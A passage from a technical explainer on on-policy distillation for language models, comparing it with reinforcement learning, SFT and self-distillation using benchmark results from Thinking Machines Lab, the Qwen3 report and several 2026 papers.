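The teacher's feedback makes "58" much less likely and "340" slightly more likely. It also makes "398", the wrong final answer, slightly more likely, because 398 is the correct sum of 340 and 58. In a real example from Thinking Machines Lab, the teacher similarly penalised the phrases that led the student to the error but not the wrong final answer.

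On average, the advantage at each position equals the negative KL divergence between the student's and the teacher's distributions, so training pulls the student towards the teacher. The formula is InstructGPT's per-token KL penalty with the sign reversed and the teacher in place of the SFT model, and there is no reward model. Developers whose code already has such a penalty can therefore switch to distillation by changing one line.

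This version scores each token only by its own log-ratio. The exact gradient for the whole answer also includes the log-ratios of later tokens, since an early choice affects everything after it. Thinking Machines Lab tried including them and saw no improvement. Leaving them out also lets the student learn from unfinished answers.

### What distillation saves

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares the two methods on an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned from a teacher's written answers. Both runs started from the same checkpoint and used only maths and coding questions:

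| Training | AIME'24, one attempt | AIME'24, 64 attempts | AIME'25, one attempt | AIME'25, 64 attempts | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 55.0% | 90.0% | 42.8% | 83.3% | not reported |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 90.0% | 55.5% | 83.3% | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 93.3% | 65.5% | 86.7% | 1,800 |

Distillation did better than reinforcement learning with a tenth of the GPU-hours, and led on a coding benchmark by 60.3% to 52.9%. It was the only method that raised the share of problems solved within 64 attempts, which the Qwen team took as a sign that a teacher can extend what the student can solve. But each AIME has 30 problems, so that gain was one extra problem per test. Distillation's 1,800 GPU-hours also exclude those used to train the teacher.

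Thinking Machines Lab began with a similar 8-billion-parameter model that scored 60% on AIME'24 after SFT on 400,000 prompts. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised its score to 70%. Extrapolating from the earlier part of the curve, reaching 70% with more SFT would take roughly 2 million prompts. By that estimate, distillation used 9 times less computation if the demonstrations already existed, or about 30 times less if the teacher had to generate them.

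The teacher in this run was Qwen3-8B, a fully trained model the same size as the student, although the cost estimate conservatively assumes a 32-billion-parameter teacher. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* reports that Qwen3-8B scores 76.0% on AIME'24, slightly above the student. Neither comparison includes the teacher's training. Leaving it out is reasonable for a developer who can download a suitable teacher, but not for one who has to train it first.

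In a third experiment, Thinking Machines Lab trained a base model with reinforcement learning, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. Reinforcement learning had taken 70 steps to reach its final performance, and distillation took fewer than 10. Distillation used an estimated 50 to 100 times less computation, partly because it worked with shorter answers and smaller batches. But it could start only after reinforcement learning had produced the teacher, so the two runs together used more computation than reinforcement learning alone.

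The experiment supports part of the argument about scarce feedback. Once a good policy exists, feedback on every token can transfer it very quickly. Training on 5,120 answers to a single maths question brought the student close to the teacher's AIME'24 score. Most of the computation in the original run had therefore gone into finding a better policy, and the teacher's probabilities do not show how to improve on the teacher.

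Distillation can also repair damage from other training. After Thinking Machines Lab finetuned Qwen3-8B on company documents mixed with chat data, the model's score on an instruction-following test fell from 85% to 79%. Distilling from the original Qwen3-8B brought the score back to 83%, and the model kept what it had learned from the documents. By contrast, SFT made a model worse at following instructions even when the training data was the model's own unfiltered answers.

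### When a stronger teacher does not help

Choosing the strongest available teacher can fail completely. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, compares two teachers for a 1.5-billion-parameter student, itself a product of SFT on DeepSeek-R1's answers. One teacher was a copy of the student that had gone through further reinforcement learning, and training with it closed more than 80% of the gap between student and teacher. The other was a 7-billion-parameter model from the same DeepSeek family that was slightly better at maths than the first teacher, but the student did not improve at all when trained with it.

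They then used the small model trained with reinforcement learning as the student and the 7-billion-parameter model as its teacher. Although the teacher had the higher benchmark score, the student fell back to about its level before reinforcement learning. Distilling from the student's own earlier version had almost the same effect. A higher benchmark score therefore does not guarantee that a teacher's probabilities contain anything useful for the student.

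Li and colleagues propose that for distillation to succeed, the teacher needs abilities that the student has not already had the chance to learn from the same data, and the two models need compatible ways of reasoning. They measured compatibility as the share of the student's most likely next tokens that were also among the teacher's. This overlap rose from about 72% to over 91% in successful runs and hardly changed in failed ones. When the models were too different, it helped to train the student with SFT on 200,000 of the teacher's answers before distillation.

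On average, the failed teacher scored the student's correct answers higher than its wrong ones, and it separated the two about as well as the successful teacher did. Li and colleagues suspect that its signals for individual tokens partly cancelled each other out, but they did not test this. Like a reward model, a teacher can rank finished answers well and still give poor guidance for training.

*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports a similar reversal, in which a 1.7-billion-parameter student benefited less from a 4-billion-parameter teacher trained with reinforcement learning than from a teacher its own size.

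A teacher's feedback also becomes less useful as the student's answer gets longer. Li and colleagues cut the student's answers off at different points and let the teacher finish them. After 1,000 tokens, the teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's, but after 16,000 it was only 2 points higher. By then the text was so far from what the teacher would have written that the teacher's feedback added little. Training worked best when answers were limited to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens, while limits of 10,000 and 15,000 led to collapses late in training. These results count against the idea that dense feedback should help most on long tasks, where a single final reward is weakest.

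Errors early in an answer have a similar effect. After a mistake, the teacher may assign high probability to more of the same mistake, like "398" in the example. Thinking Machines Lab calls the teacher's feedback "unhackable" because a student can score well only by writing text the teacher finds probable, but here that text may be wrong. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) finds that distillation works when most of the student's text is already correct, and can fail when training concentrates on problems the student gets wrong. The student then moves closer to the teacher without becoming more accurate. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) points out that distillation also doesn't check whether the teacher can solve the problem, so a student that has caught up with the teacher on some problems may receive misleading feedback on them.

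### How far the student can go

*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) compared the accuracy of students with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to that of an 8-billion-parameter teacher. Without a separate reasoning phase, the students reached 55%, 74% and 92% of the teacher's accuracy. After SFT on short solutions, students using long reasoning reached 34%, 46% and 76% of a much stronger teacher's accuracy.

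Distillation, like ordinary reinforcement learning, mostly made the student more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. Problems it had never solved before training contributed at most an eighth of the improvement. One exception was AIME 2026, where the share of problems the largest student solved within 48 attempts rose from 40% to 70%. In every comparison, the trained student solved fewer problems with one attempt than it had solved with 32 or 48 attempts before training. The paper calls this a ceiling, but the comparison is weaker evidence of a limit, because reaching that ceiling would require solving on the first try every problem the student had solved in any of those attempts.

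Small students also stopped finishing their answers. The smallest one ended its reasoning in 58% of training answers in the first five steps, but in only 11% in the next five. The teacher gives feedback only on tokens the student writes, so it can reinforce stopping at a good point only if the student stops there. The teacher would also have discouraged stopping elsewhere, because in a typical answer that ran to the length limit, it never gave stopping a probability above about one in ten million.

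Changing the distillation objective can let a student outperform its teacher. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), a 0.6-billion-parameter student trained with a modified form of distillation eventually outscored its 8-billion-parameter teacher, which scored 64.5% on a set of logic puzzles. With ordinary on-policy distillation, the student scored lower than the teacher.

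It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from training on the student's own text. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) compared distillation on the student's own answers (on-policy) with distillation on answers it did not write (off-policy). On-policy training sometimes generalised better to harder tasks, but the learning rate and the direction of the KL divergence explained substantially more of the differences in results. The students had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the answers were at most 2,000 tokens long, which gave errors less room to compound than in long reasoning.

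### A model that grades itself after seeing the answer

A developer without a stronger teacher can give the policy an advantage over itself. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, use one model in both roles. The student sees only the problem and writes an answer. The teacher is a frozen copy of the starting model that also sees a written solution $y^*$, and it gives a probability for each possible next token at every point in the student's answer. Training minimises the divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

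$$\mathbb{E}_{y\ \text{from}\ \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\ \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}D\big(\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,y^*,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens and $D$ is a measure of divergence. A model that has read "17 × 4 = 68" should give "58" a low probability, even if it often makes that slip on its own.

Zhao and colleagues tested this on three sets of competition problems, using Qwen3 models that had already learned to reason. The table gives average accuracy, and the last two columns show the best checkpoint of each run:

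| Model size | Before training | SFT | GRPO | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 37.1% | 35.8% | 37.7% | 43.4% |
| 4 billion | 61.2% | 58.6% | 62.7% | 63.6% |
| 8 billion | 61.8% | 59.8% | 64.0% | 64.8% |

Self-distillation used one answer of up to 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO used eight of up to 16,000. Within 100 steps, more than half of GRPO's batches had no variation in reward and so produced no update, which fits the argument that pass/fail rewards waste attempts. However, self-distillation also had more information, since its teacher was given a full worked solution while GRPO used the reference only to check final answers. For the two larger models, self-distillation led GRPO by less than a point, and that lead depended on picking the best checkpoint. After 100 steps, self-distillation was slightly behind GRPO's best result for both models.

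The teacher and student often disagreed more about stylistic wording, such as connecting phrases, than about numbers and operators, so style unexpectedly dominated the updates. Zhao and colleagues capped how much any one token could contribute, which stopped accuracy from collapsing.

Seeing the answer can also make the teacher a bad guide. A model that knows the answer is 408 might give "408" a high probability before doing any multiplication. A student trained to match it would learn to state an answer it hasn't worked out. *MASS* (2026) describes this as the method's central difficulty, because the guidance has to remain useful when the solution is no longer available. It hides different parts of the solution from the teacher and keeps only the more reliable corrections. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review, cites an experiment in which access to such information made reasoning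 models up to 17% worse in relative terms. The review suggests that the risk grows as the teacher sees more of the solution. *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information* (2026) also notes that several studies found harm on long reasoning.

*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), the most sceptical test so far, re-examined Zhao and colleagues' method and a related one on code, science, tool use and maths, with models of up to 14 billion parameters. The gains did not consistently carry over to unseen problems, and most of them came from overfitting or the transfer of existing habits. The updates also pointed in a quite different direction from the policy gradient, which would directly raise the expected reward. So although self-distillation gives far more feedback per attempt, that feedback may not be about how to succeed at the task.

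### Sparse rewards for the teacher, dense feedback for the student

In *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a way to combine the two kinds of feedback to get a good small model from a limited set of problems with checkable answers. They used the problems to train a larger model with GRPO, rather than training the small model on them directly. The larger model then served as a teacher for the small one, the student, in two stages. In a warm-up, the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities on answers the teacher had written. In the second stage, on-policy distillation, it learned to match them on its own answers.

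They compared these plans on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student with an 8-billion-parameter teacher:

| How the student learned | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on the student | 75.9% | 19.8% |
| GRPO on the teacher, then both stages | 79.3% | 25.2% |
| GRPO on the teacher, then on-policy distillation only | 77.6% | 23.0% |
| GRPO on the teacher, then SFT on its answers only | 76.0% | 22.4% |
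| No GRPO on the teacher, then both stages | 71.5% | 15.0% |

Dense feedback from a much larger teacher that had not yet been trained with GRPO produced a worse student than sparse rewards did. The result was the same for Llama models on maths and Qwen2.5 models on code. Sang and colleagues conclude that sparse rewards suit models that can explore and discover better behaviour, and that dense feedback suits passing this behaviour to a smaller model. A larger model solves hard problems more often, so more of its attempts produce a useful update.

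The small model could still benefit from sparse rewards later. In another experiment, Sang and colleagues used half of the problems for the teacher and the distillation, after which the student scored 75.4% on MATH-500. GRPO on the other half then raised its score to 78.5%, while further training on the first half raised it only to 75.7%. This fits the usual advice to raise the pass rate before relying on rewards.

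The comparison held the number of checked problems constant but not the computation, and GRPO takes considerably more computation on an 8-billion-parameter model than on a 1.7-billion-parameter one. A developer with plenty of problems and few GPUs might choose differently. The approach makes most sense for a company that trains models in several sizes, since one teacher can serve many students. The teacher and student must also divide text into the same tokens. The largest teacher in these experiments had 70 billion parameters.

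DeepSeek reached a similar view from a larger comparison. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with SFT on DeepSeek-R1's answers scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, while the same base model scored 47.0% after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is the efficient way to improve small models, but that surpassing the best existing models may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.
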